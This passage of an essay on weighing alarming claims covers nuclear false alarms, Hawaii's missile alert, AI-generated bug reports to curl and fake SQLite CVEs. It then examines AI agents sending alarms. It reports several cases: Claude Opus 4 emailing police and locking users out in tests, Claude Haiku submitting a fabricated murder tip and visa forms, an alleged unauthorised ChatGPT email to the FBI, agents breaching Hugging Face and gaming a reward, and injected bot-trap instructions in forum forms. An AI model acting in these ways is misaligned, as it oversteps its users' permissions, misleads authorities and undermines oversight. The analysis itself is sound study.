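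The check took only a few minutes, but a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about ten, so the military took precautions while it was checking. Fighter planes took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president could command the armed forces in a nuclear war, without the president on board. All of them could land again when the alarm turned out to be false.

On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, more. Bomber crews went to their planes and started the engines. The command's officers called NORAD, whose sensors had detected nothing. The screens then cleared, but soon showed launches again, this time from Soviet land bases. Screens at the Pentagon showed a different attack. These inconsistencies were another reason for doubt, because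 all the screens were supposed to display the same information.

The cause was a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar. NORAD continually tested the lines to the command centres by sending messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip occasionally turned a zero into a two. Engineers kept the equipment running so that they could find the fault, and on 6 June it raised another false alarm. Crews started their engines again, even though the same system had just raised a false alarm.

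In both years, the fault was between the sensors and the screens, so a telephone call to the sensor operators bypassed it. A similar call would not have helped Petrov, because the error came from his sensors, just as the engineer's came from a corrupted log.

### Why a good outcome proves little

Petrov is famous because he was right, but the outcome doesn't show whether his reasons were good. If the missiles had been real, people would probably remember him as the officer who explained away an attack, even though his reasons would have been the same. Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed them all without checking would have the same perfect record as the officers who called the radar stations.

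Petrov's decision is better judged by what he knew and the harm each mistake would have done. If his superiors had believed a false warning and launched, they would have killed millions of people and provoked a real attack. If he had wrongly called a real attack false, his superiors would have lost some of their time to respond, but launching would not have stopped the missiles already in the air. Under the rule for when to act on a doubtful claim, a launch would need near certainty, if anything could justify it, and Petrov's evidence fell far short of that, even at 50-50 odds of a real attack.

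But he could have reported the alarm as "unconfirmed, and probably a malfunction," which would have described what he knew more accurately than calling it false. He may have feared what his superiors would do with such a report. It is also uncertain how much depended on him. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would not have launched on a satellite warning alone.

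The officers in 1979 and 1980 are easier to defend, because their procedure would have worked whether or not the attack was real. If it had been real, the sensor operators would probably have confirmed it, and the bombers would have been ready to leave.

### Hawaii's missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, mobile phones across Hawaii displayed an official alert that a ballistic missile was approaching. It told people to seek shelter immediately and said that it was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it during an unannounced exercise, and he did not need a second person's approval to do so. According to the Federal Communications Commission's April 2018 report, he said he had believed the attack was real. The recorded message that began the exercise included the word "exercise", but also the sentence "This is not a drill".

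State officials confirmed with the American military within about three minutes that there was no missile. The agency posted a denial on Twitter at 8:20, but didn't send a correction to people's phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. Officials had estimated that a missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to arrive, so anyone who waited for an official message on their phone would have received it after a real missile had landed.

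The outdoor sirens that should have accompanied a real alert were silent in most places, and some residents took this as a sign that something was wrong. The silence was weak evidence, because sirens can fail and people in some places did hear them. Going indoors was little trouble for most people, and they could have kept looking for confirmation there.

In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions to an Errant Warning of a Ballistic Missile Threat* (2019), Murthy and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared tweets about the alert from the 38 minutes before the correction with those from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, expressed fear and tried to find out whether it was genuine. Afterwards, many criticised the authorities and said they would not trust future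 alerts, and some complained that they hadn't known what to do.

These tweets show that people looked for confirmation even though an official source had told them to act at once. They don't show how common this was, because most residents didn't tweet. They also don't show whether the people who asked if the alert was real had already taken shelter or were putting it off.

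## Security reports written with AI and the people who must check them

People who maintain widely used software also receive alarming messages, mostly from strangers. A typical message claims that an attacker could use a flaw in the software to take over its users' computers. If the maintainers ignore a true claim, an attacker may find the flaw before they fix it. Checking a false claim can take them hours or days. But unlike Petrov, they can usually determine whether the claim is true, because they have the source code and can run the program themselves.

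One such program is curl, which transfers data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that phones, cars, televisions and other devices contain perhaps thirty billion copies of it. In 2019, with help from the company HackerOne, the curl project set up a *bug bounty*, which pays strangers for reporting security flaws. Most people who send reports have never sent one to curl before, and many use pseudonyms, so the maintainers rarely have a record to judge them by.

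The bounty was for *vulnerabilities*, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. Six years into the programme, Stenberg counted 520 reports, of which 78 (15%) had identified vulnerabilities and 104 ordinary bugs. He had marked only 11 as "AI slop", his term for worthless reports generated with AI.

### A report with nothing real in it

Stenberg (2026) examines one piece of slop in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides for a talk. The report attributed a crash to a function that doesn't exist in curl's code, and the crash doesn't happen either. The report also included a made-up session from gdb, a tool for examining a program as it runs or after it crashes, with made-up contents of the processor's registers at the moment of the crash.

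If these details had been genuine, they would have been good evidence. A maintainer can discover in seconds that a function doesn't exist, but other false reports refer to real code and take longer to refute. Seth Larson, quoted by Socket, cites a report about urllib3, a library for the Python programming language. A scanning tool had found that the code mentioned SSLv2, an insecure protocol, and the reporter called this a flaw, even though the code mentioned SSLv2 to switch it off.

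Some false reports came with code that was supposed to demonstrate the flaw. In one week of September 2025, Stenberg received two whose code didn't use curl at all. He also received several very accurate reports that week, so he couldn't stop reading the reports.

### A record that went out of date twice

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg writes that the share of reports that identified a vulnerability was once more than 15% but fell below 5% in 2025. In slides from early 2026, he estimates that 30% to 70% of submissions were slop, but notes that the exact rate is hard to assess. Reports that weren't obviously slop had also become worse, and he presumes that AI had misled the people who wrote them.

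In January 2026, the project received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, and dealing with them took a good while, but none identified a vulnerability. By the 16th, it had received twenty reports that year, according to Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week*.

The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January, to remove the incentive to make up flaws. It also left HackerOne and took reports through GitHub, the website that hosts its code. Stenberg wrote on 27 February that only eight had arrived that month, one of which identified a vulnerability. But GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

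According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem for curl by April, although almost every report now involved AI.

| Period | Reports received | Share that identified vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | 520 | 15% |
| 2025 | More than twice the earlier rate | Below 5% |
| February 2026, no reward | 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Spring 2026, no reward | About twice the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |

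Anyone who judged a 2025 report by curl's earlier record would have overestimated its chance of being right by at least a factor of three. In April 2026, the 2025 record was too pessimistic a guide to new reports. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that slop had practically disappeared since spring, but that a sizeable portion of users still believed curl was suffering from it.

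Discounting old errors makes sense when the source has changed, but a short recent record may not show that it has. The chance that at least one of eight reports identifies a vulnerability is about 34% if 5% of reports do so overall, and about 73% if 15% do. One success in February was therefore only weak evidence of improvement.

The maintainers noticed the change because they kept checking reports. If they had rejected every report that seemed to come from an AI, they would have missed it, along with real findings that arrived while slop was still common. In mid-December 2025, two of the week's six reports were clearly slop, but Stenberg noted that AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

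It is hard to tell how much ending the bounty helped. When someone asked what curl had changed, bagder replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He told Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, that many other projects had seen the same improvement, including ones that don't use HackerOne. This is good evidence that better tools mattered. But his poll of other projects was informal, and maintainers with nothing to report may not have answered.

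But curl had made a change when it stopped paying bounties. Slop still reached the new inbox in February, so removing the reward didn't end it at once. Money alone doesn't explain the earlier flood either, since HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful increase in reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. The end of the bounty may have discouraged people who made up flaws, while better tools helped others find real ones.

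### What a working demonstration proves

GitHub kept its bounty for reports of flaws in its own products, but in May 2026 it began requiring every report to include a working *proof of concept*, a demonstration that lets the receiver reproduce the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, the demonstration must also show how an attacker could exploit the flaw and what harm would follow.

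A proof of concept saves maintainers work. Without one, as Stenberg points out in a guide on daniel.haxx.se, they have to write it themselves, because they need it to understand the flaw and test the repair. It is also harder to fake than a description, because maintainers can run it. They should do so on an isolated machine, since it is code from a stranger, and check that it uses their program. If it does and the program crashes, the crash is real, whether a person or an AI wrote the report.

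The maintainers still have to decide whether the crash is a security risk. In late 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a demonstration. Stenberg gives the team's initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
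| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only 5 (11%) were vulnerabilities. The change proposed in the one wrong finding would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability, so it might have counted a few more of these findings as vulnerabilities earlier in the year.

Curl's other figures give a rough estimate of how much a working demonstration should change a maintainer's mind. In 2026, roughly 15% of ordinary reports identified vulnerabilities and another 43% identified other bugs. If demonstrations worked for all of these reports and none of the rest, a working demonstration would raise the probability of a vulnerability from 15% to 15/58, or about 26%. The true increase is probably smaller, because a demonstration can also work when the program is behaving as intended.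 In May, Anthropic's Mythos model reviewed curl and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the team accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug, and found that the other three were shortcomings curl's documentation already described.

Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends on what an attacker would need to exploit it and what they would gain. One bug made curl accept the wrong security certificate for an address that began with a dot, such as https://.example.com/. Ordinary internet addresses can't begin with a dot, so an attacker would usually need access to the victim's own computer or network. Everyone in the dispute that followed accepted that the bug was real. The maintainers fixed it in December 2025 but refused to call it a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the non-profit that runs the international catalogue of vulnerabilities. MITRE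 asked the maintainers for their reasons three times and agreed with them in June 2026.

Even experienced maintainers find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was "just a bug". AI tools haven't solved this problem, but they have made flaws much easier to demonstrate. A reporter once had to work hard to build a demonstration, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. Requiring a demonstration therefore still keeps out invented flaws, but it no longer does much to limit the number of reports.

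### Honest reporters pay for other people's errors

GitHub also uses the sender's record. HackerOne gives each reporter scores based on earlier submissions, and GitHub warned that reports of problems it had already ruled out could lower those scores. A good record can help a later report get attention.

Stenberg found that HackerOne's reputation system and other settings weren't enough to save curl's bounty, and that people could waste the team's time with little or no penalty. He banned people who sent slop and published a list of their reports. After the bounty ended, he still expected to need more information about reporters' past behavior, including towards other projects. But a reputation score is little help in judging first-time reporters, who make up most of those reporting to curl.

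When maintainers know nothing about the sender, they must judge a report by the record of reporters in general. Judged by that record, an honest newcomer's report in 2025 had about a 1 in 20 chance of being right, however careful she had been. She also had to wait while the maintainers dealt with other people's mistaken reports, and from February 2026 she could no longer earn a reward from curl.

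The problem also affects known experts. Shubham Shah, a security researcher who has reported flaws for a decade, told Help Net Security that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He said he couldn't see himself continuing to send original research to programmes that failed to distinguish him from someone with no credibility. If people like him leave, the remaining reports will be less accurate on average, and maintainers will have more reason to doubt each new one.

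Some people suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. A fee would discourage people who know their report is probably worthless. Stenberg objected that it would also keep out some who had found real flaws, and that collecting it worldwide would be a burden. His own solution also had a drawback for honest reporters, but they could still submit their findings.

### How invented flaws entered a government database

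In July 2026, somebody used a new GitHub repository to publish 55 descriptions of vulnerabilities, many of them in SQLite, a widely used database program. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, an analysis for the security company JFrog, Berger (2026) concluded that 54 were completely fabricated and one described a real bug.

Berger explains the tests for six of the claims. One claim cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has only 2,706 lines in that version of SQLite. Two others cited functions that SQLite's developers hadn't yet added. None of the six demonstrations caused a crash. Three ran normally, and three failed before reaching the supposedly faulty code.

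Yet the claims had passed through several organisations that a reader might reasonably have trusted.

| Organisation | What it did | What a reader might have assumed |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Gave claims official catalogue numbers | Someone had verified the flaws |
| US National Vulnerability Database | Listed the six SQLite claims with "high" or "critical" severity scores | Government experts had examined them |
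| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Agreed with the critical ratings | A second agency had confirmed the danger |
| Red Hat, a software company | Rated one claim 10 out of 10, then lowered it to 7.6 | Its engineers had reproduced the flaw |

None of these steps required anyone to reproduce a flaw. Coopersmith (2026) explains in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE and most other bodies that assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's software trust the requester to have verified the claim, often because they lack the money or the software to check it themselves.

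A severity score rates how much harm a flaw could do if it exists, so an invented flaw can score as highly as a real one. Several scores for the same unverified description are not independent evidence that the flaw exists.

People once had better reason to trust the database. Its staff used to analyse and validate new entries by hand, but according to Berger they largely stopped in February 2024 because there were too many. Anyone who still took a listing as proof that an entry had been checked was relying on a good record that was out of date. Others would later rely on curl's bad record after it, too, had gone out of date.

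The SQLite developers could have quickly shown many of the claims to be false, but Richard Hipp, who leads the project, says MITRE never contacted them. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026), a discussion on the project's forum, he complains that MITRE accepts entries from anyone without validation but demands validation before removing them. Another participant compared MITRE to a librarian who records claims without vouching for them. A third replied that MITRE had assigned these CVE numbers itself, so its rules made it responsible for the entries' accuracy and for contacting SQLite.

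MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, two days after Hipp's first post. Only some of the 54 claims had appeared in the public catalogue by then, so not all of them reached the government's database. It is unclear who published the claims or why.

Hipp advised people to assume that new entries about SQLite were probably fake. That was sensible that week, but as a lasting rule it would risk dismissing valid reports, as would ignoring every AI-written report to curl. Another participant in the discussion noted that a few earlier SQLite entries had been valid. Looking up the cited function or line is a better rule because it takes little time and still works when the share of fake entries changes.

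Companies often can't do even this for every entry, so they let software open a repair task whenever a critical one appears. Berger warns that an AI agent given such a task might try to repair code that doesn't exist and change other code unnecessarily. Someone should confirm that the flaw exists before the agent changes anything.

### When most of the reports are worth reading

Curl's maintainers had more to do even as the reports got better. Reports arrived about twice as often in spring 2026 as in 2025 and were at least three times as likely to identify a vulnerability. The team therefore had at least six times as many vulnerabilities to deal with in the same length of time. For each one, the maintainers have to write a fix, find out which versions are affected and publish a detailed warning. Stenberg says in his slides that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports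 take longer.

The slides also quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assuming each finding takes half an hour to check, checking them all would cost about $128,000. Each finding cost about 9 cents to generate and would cost about $36 to check. A company could start with the 1,000 findings rated most serious, but checking those would still cost about $36,000.

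Duplicate reports add to the work because someone has to read each one far enough to recognise it as a duplicate. Linus Torvalds, creator of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Because these reports come from the same tools, they don't independently confirm a flaw. Torvalds asked people reporting flaws to read the documentation and write a fix too.

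Duplicate reports show that a flaw is easy to find, which makes fixing it more urgent. People who report a flaw usually keep it secret until the maintainers have fixed it. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the HAProxy software, told Elektroniktidningen that this secrecy is pointless when anyone with a common tool could find and publish the same flaw the next day.

By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them and worried about his colleagues' health. The project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency came to light, but he acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. When the project began accepting reports again in August,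 Stenberg received the first within 30 minutes.

On 15 September, someone at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, which she had found with OSS Scanner. Under certain conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and curl's team confirmed the vulnerability within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the same report had arrived in July, the team would not have handled it until August. The demonstration proved that the attack was possible, but outside the test environment it would have worked only under an unlikely combination of conditions, and Stenberg thought a crash was more likely.

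Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to submit less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, and to send only those that seem highly dangerous to the private inbox. Over 90% of earlier submissions were quickly recognisable as not highly serious, and reporters almost never understate a flaw, so few dangerous ones should appear in public by mistake. The new policy gives attackers more time to exploit minor flaws before users get a fix. Stenberg regrets this but sees no way to avoid it.

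The 45 findings from OSS Scanner arrived ten days later. Stenberg considered them so trivial that he wrote that he might reconsider curl's participation if this continued. Nearly all described real problems, and the same scanner had found the dangerous flaw in September.

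## Alarming messages sent by AI agents

A person usually decided to send the reports that curl received, even when AI had found the flaw and written the text. An AI agent with an email account or a web browser can send an alarming message without asking anyone. The recipient may not know that an agent wrote it, or what the agent was trying to do.

### Reports to the authorities in tests of Claude Opus 4

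Anthropic described this behaviour in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the model behaved in tests. In some scenarios, testers gave the model evidence that its user was doing something seriously wrong, tools for acting on it, and an instruction to take initiative. The model often responded drastically, for example by locking the user out of computer systems or emailing the police and the press.

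The finding caused an outcry, mostly over a tweet by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman. Dubach, in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, attributes the anger mainly to people misunderstanding the conditions needed for such a report. Other models do this too. The programmer Simon Willison gave various models evidence of fraud and a tool for sending email, and found that "they pretty much all will" report it. thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, argues that Anthropic made the effort to find and publish a rare behaviour that other companies' models share.

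The system card warned that such reports could be wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. In an invented example, agents read the accounts of 10,000 companies. Ten are committing fraud, and another 100 only look as if they are, because the agents haven't seen some contract or approval. If they report all 110, about 9% of the reports are true, even though the agents misread nothing.

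A regulator who receives one of these reports can ask the company for the missing document. Asking the agent to check again would not help, because it would reread the same incomplete files. Anthropic's tests are an extreme example. The testers had made up the wrongdoing, so an email that reached a real regulator could have described its evidence accurately and still been false.

No real authority had to judge these messages. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* said that only researchers had seen models behave this way, as far as its author could tell. It also predicted that police and legislators would want to keep the behaviour once they knew it was possible, because it might help them catch criminals. Whether it would help depends on how many of the reports are true, and tests with invented crimes can't measure that.

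### A false tip about a murder

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model, submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The message began, "I may have information regarding this case". The model described a made-up memory of a person "matching the description" near the street named on the page at around the time of the crime, and asked the police to get in touch.

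Anthropic was testing the model on randomly selected web pages, asking it to think of example tasks and carry them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's report on the instructions, which forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, says the model was told to fill in forms without submitting them, and sometimes submitted one by mistake because it expected a confirmation page. The two descriptions may refer to different tests. The first is the better guide to the test that produced the tip because it quotes Anthropic directly.

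Within a minute, an investigator could have found two reasons to doubt the tip. The police page contained no description of a suspect for anyone to match, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, which cites Bloomberg. The writer also asked the police to make contact but left the fields for a name and contact details blank. Neither fact proves that a tip is false, since a real witness might have heard a description elsewhere and might be too afraid of the murderer to give a name. But even if the police had believed the tip, they could have done little with it, because they had nobody to question and no detail to investigate.

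Nobody read the tip before Anthropic told Philadelphia police about it. Police then found it in the website's records and confirmed that the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). If it had passed the spam filter, a person would still have reviewed it before sending it to investigators.

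The spam filter got the right result, but like Petrov's decision, it is hard to judge by one good outcome. Officials did not explain why it stopped the tip. If it stops every message without contact details, it also stops tips from witnesses who are too frightened to give them.

Anthropic found the tip by rereading records of its own tests. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and later including many others in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.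 They also said they had found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems, and that Anthropic had ended the testing process responsible and added a further check to future tests.

Claude Haiku's error was different from the one the Opus 4 system card had warned about, in which an agent has some evidence but its files are incomplete. Claude Haiku had no evidence about the murder, and Anthropic's report concludes that it had "only been producing example content for the task". It would presumably have filled in the form the same way whatever had happened on that street. In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, this is a completely unreliable source, so its tip should not change the probability of the claim.

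The tip was anonymous, so the police could not judge the sender by its record. Anthropic's models did have a relevant record. A State Department official confirmed that one of them had submitted 19 visa applications to the department's live website in August 2025 and another in May 2026, and that the department processed none of them. But Anthropic did not disclose those applications until October, and even if the police had known about them in July, nothing in the tip connected it to the company.

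### Two emails to a security expert

Bruce Schneier is a well-known writer on computer security, and people often write to him about security problems. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) published two emails whose senders each claimed to be an autonomous AI agent. He called the emails "vaguely coherent" and guessed that the models' training data had led them to write to him.

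The first sender, which signed itself "Tenner", claimed to be a copy of Claude with a rented server, $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It reported that identity checks had not stopped it once in twenty hours, because it met other obstacles first, such as puzzles meant to keep out bots, blocks on data-centre addresses and rules about account age. It added that websites treated it the same whether or not it declared itself an AI, which it thought gave bots a reason to hide.

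The second sender had surveyed Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of the 477 sites that responded, 257 required newcomers to fill in an application, and eight of those had put an instruction in the form to catch bots. The instruction on the largest, lemmy.ml, was to ignore everything else and type the answer to 24 + 24. Another site had hidden its instruction in invisible characters.

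Neither sender reported an emergency or asked Schneier to do anything, so they lacked one common reason to lie. The first sender needed money, however, and a mention by Schneier might have brought it some, although it wrote that it would rather have its results used than receive funding.

| Claim | How someone could test it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| lemmy.ml's form tells bots to answer 24 + 24 | Read the form, which is public | Whether the form has changed since the survey |
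| Eight of 257 forms contain such instructions | Run the survey tool that the sender published, or read a sample of the forms | Whether the tool overlooks some instructions |
| One form contains invisible text | Examine the characters in all the forms | Who put the text there, and why |
| Mail servers accepted six of the first sender's seven emails | Look at the records of the sending and receiving servers | Whether another server would get the same result |
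| The sender is an AI acting on its own | Nothing in the emails makes this possible | Almost everything |

A reader can start checking the second email using only its own text. Eight out of 257 is 3.1%, as the sender wrote. The hidden text supposedly has 59 characters, but the decoded sentence has only 56. Invisible markers at the start and end might account for the other three. Such checks can expose a careless invention, but someone who made up a survey could also get the percentages right.

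The two emails also offer a rough check on each other. The first sender reported that Google and Protonmail accepted mail from its server, and concluded that large providers are lenient. The second wrote that most providers would not accept mail from its server, so it had used another company to deliver the message. Both could be right, because providers judge each server by its address. But the first sender's result may depend on its server's address, and seven emails from one server are too few to support a general conclusion.

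The second sender withheld the name of the site with the invisible text, because publishing it would make the trap useless. Missing evidence is hard to interpret when a sender can have an honest reason like this for withholding it. Here the omission matters little, since anyone who examines all 257 forms should find the site.

The sender's identity is much harder to check. The second email told Schneier to verify the sender at its website. A matching statement there would show that whoever runs the website also sent the email, but not whether the sender is a program, a person, or a person who tells a program what to write. The first sender's claim to be Claude is similarly hard to check.

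This doesn't matter for most of the Lemmy survey, because whether the forms contain those instructions doesn't depend on who counted them. It matters more for the first email, because the sender presented its failures as the experience of an AI that openly said it was one. A person could still test the main claim by writing a simple program that identifies itself as a bot and checking whether websites treat it differently from one that doesn't.

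Schneier reported no earlier dealings with either sender. The first offered a public log of its activities, including its errors and two corrections. The sender chose what to put in the log, and small errors are easy to admit, so these admissions are weaker evidence of credibility than they seem.

Schneier published the emails but did not report testing their claims. One reader suggested spreading the word online that Schneier doesn't answer emails from AI agents, so that future models would learn this from their training data. That might spare him some reading, but it would discourage accurate reports as much as worthless ones.

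### Hotlines for agents to report other agents

Some researchers, unlike Schneier, have asked agents to write to them. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported on 16 September that two new hotlines let agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, runs the AI Contact Hotline. The other is the AI Agent Hotline, which Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* attributes to unnamed security researchers.

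The hotlines serve agents with different levels of internet access. Developers often confine an agent to a closed environment where it can read web pages but not send data. But the agent has to request a page's address to read it, and Greenblatt's hotline lets it write a report into that address. The server records the report along with the request. The AI Agent Hotline is for agents with unrestricted access, which can send a report with a single command and choose to make it public, according to Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien*.

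The AI Agent Hotline also offers text that developers can copy into their agents' instructions. Under this text, an agent should report immediately if it finds credible signs of unauthorised access, a security breach or misuse of login details. The text is clearer about what to report than about what evidence is needed. "Credible" leaves the agent to decide how sure it must be, and "immediately" discourages it from checking first. The reader would have something to check if the report named the account, the time and the system, but an agent that has to fit its report into a web address has little room for these details.

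Press accounts explain how agents send reports but not how the operators screen them. The screening has to be good because almost anyone can send a report. According to Diario Popular, both services also accept reports from people. On his forum profile, Greenblatt asks people not to use his service, but a request can't keep them out. He publishes cryptographic keys in several places so that an agent can encrypt a message for him and compare the copies to check that the key is his. He has no comparable way to verify that the sender is an agent.

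Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* warns that agents may be mistaken and that people could manipulate the reports, so someone should verify each one before believing it. Somebody could manipulate a report without contacting the hotline, by planting a web page that accuses a rival's agent of stealing passwords. An honest agent that read the page might pass the accusation on.

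The hotline's operators may be unable to verify a report. Suppose Greenblatt learns that an agent at the engineer's company is copying customer data. He can't see the company's traffic records, but the engineer can, so it makes sense to pass the report to her. That works less well if the report accuses the company itself of hiding something, because then the people with the records have a reason to deny it.

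Heute reports that agents have contacted the hotlines three times. Two of the reports concerned an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. The operators have not made the third incident public. Greenblatt and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and found that about five or six had considered reporting the others, but none did. If both accounts are right, the two reports came from senders who were not involved in the attack and could have learned of it from the news.

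A quiet hotline is poor evidence that all is well, because in the one large incident researchers have examined, every agent that could have raised the alarm failed to.

Agents reported each other much more readily in an experiment by Google DeepMind. The researchers gave 100 agents 71 hard mathematical problems and warned them to follow the rules or risk losing their reward. One agent found a way to submit an answer without solving the problem, and many others copied the method. Another agent then publicly denounced the cheating. According to Davide Paglieri, the study's lead author, agents joined the opposition to the cheating as fast as the cheating had spread, and in greater numbers.

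If fifty agents report the same cheating, they may all be repeating the first accusation. In this experiment, the researchers could read the submitted answers to see whether they contained solutions. Someone running a hotline should likewise ask which agents saw the misbehaviour themselves, and count the others as one report.

### An email to the FBI that nobody has confirmed

In September 2026, a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from the user's Gmail account without permission. The user or a moderator later removed the post, but screenshots spread on X. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT seems to admit that it had "crossed a serious line". It had supposedly searched the account for FBI contacts, written and sent an email, and received a "SENT" confirmation from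 Gmail. The newspaper could not verify the story, and IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) reported that there was no independent evidence that the email had been sent.

The public evidence is therefore a set of screenshots containing the chatbot's confession. The confession can't corroborate the screenshots, because if they are fake, so is the confession. Even genuine screenshots would prove only that ChatGPT produced those words. A chatbot can describe actions it never took, as ChatGPT did in Magnus's example of the lawyer, when it claimed to have checked legal databases. It may also agree with a user who accuses it of something.

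Other records could settle most of the story, but nobody has published them.

- The Sent folder of the Gmail account would show whether the email exists, though a screenshot of it would be as easy to fake as the others.
- The FBI's copy would carry a digital signature from Google, which would confirm that the email came through Gmail.
- OpenAI's logs would show whether ChatGPT had sent it or the user had, and what the user had asked for.

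The story is possible, because a model with access to an email account can send email, and Claude Haiku had submitted its murder tip two months earlier. Some people dismissed the story for a bad reason. One wrote that it must be fake because ChatGPT "cannot do anything besides chat with you", which was once true of chatbots. But being possible does little to show that the story is true, because someone making it up would also choose something possible.

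Even if ChatGPT did send an email, nobody outside knows what it claimed. It might have reported a crime, asked a harmless question or repeated something from the user's conversation. That makes it even harder to tell how the FBI could judge the email than how the public could judge the story.

In the screenshot, the chatbot also promised not to send, forward or delete anything again without explicit instructions. The user can't test that promise in advance. Disconnecting the Gmail account would be safer, because the user could check that it was disconnected.

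### Why nobody can count these messages yet

The Philadelphia tip is the best documented of these cases, because both the sender's developer and the police confirmed it. It proves that an AI agent can send a false and alarming message to real authorities without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, readers would need Anthropic to say how many web pages its models had visited, how many of those had a form for reporting something serious, and how thoroughly it had searched the transcripts. One false tip in a thousand such forms would be a serious fault, while one in ten million might make less work for the police than prank reports from people do.

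Counting the known cases by company would also be misleading. Anthropic's models appear in most of them partly because Anthropic tests for such behaviour, rereads its transcripts and publishes what it finds. O'Reilly praised the company for this and supposed that most other developers would have preferred to keep quiet. A person who runs an agent at home probably keeps no transcripts that anyone will review, so a false tip from that agent might never be discovered.

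The cases provide even less evidence about how people respond. None includes a confirmed account of someone who received an alarming message from an agent and had to decide whether to act on it. Claude Opus 4 was writing to authorities in a test, nobody read the murder tip, and Schneier published his emails without acting on them. It is unknown whether anyone at the FBI received an email, or what the hotlines' operators did with their three reports.

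People may already be making such decisions without noticing. The AI that wrote the murder tip didn't disclose that it was an AI. If the spam filter hadn't blocked the message and Anthropic had never reviewed its transcripts, the police would probably have treated the message as a vague tip from a witness who was afraid to leave a name.
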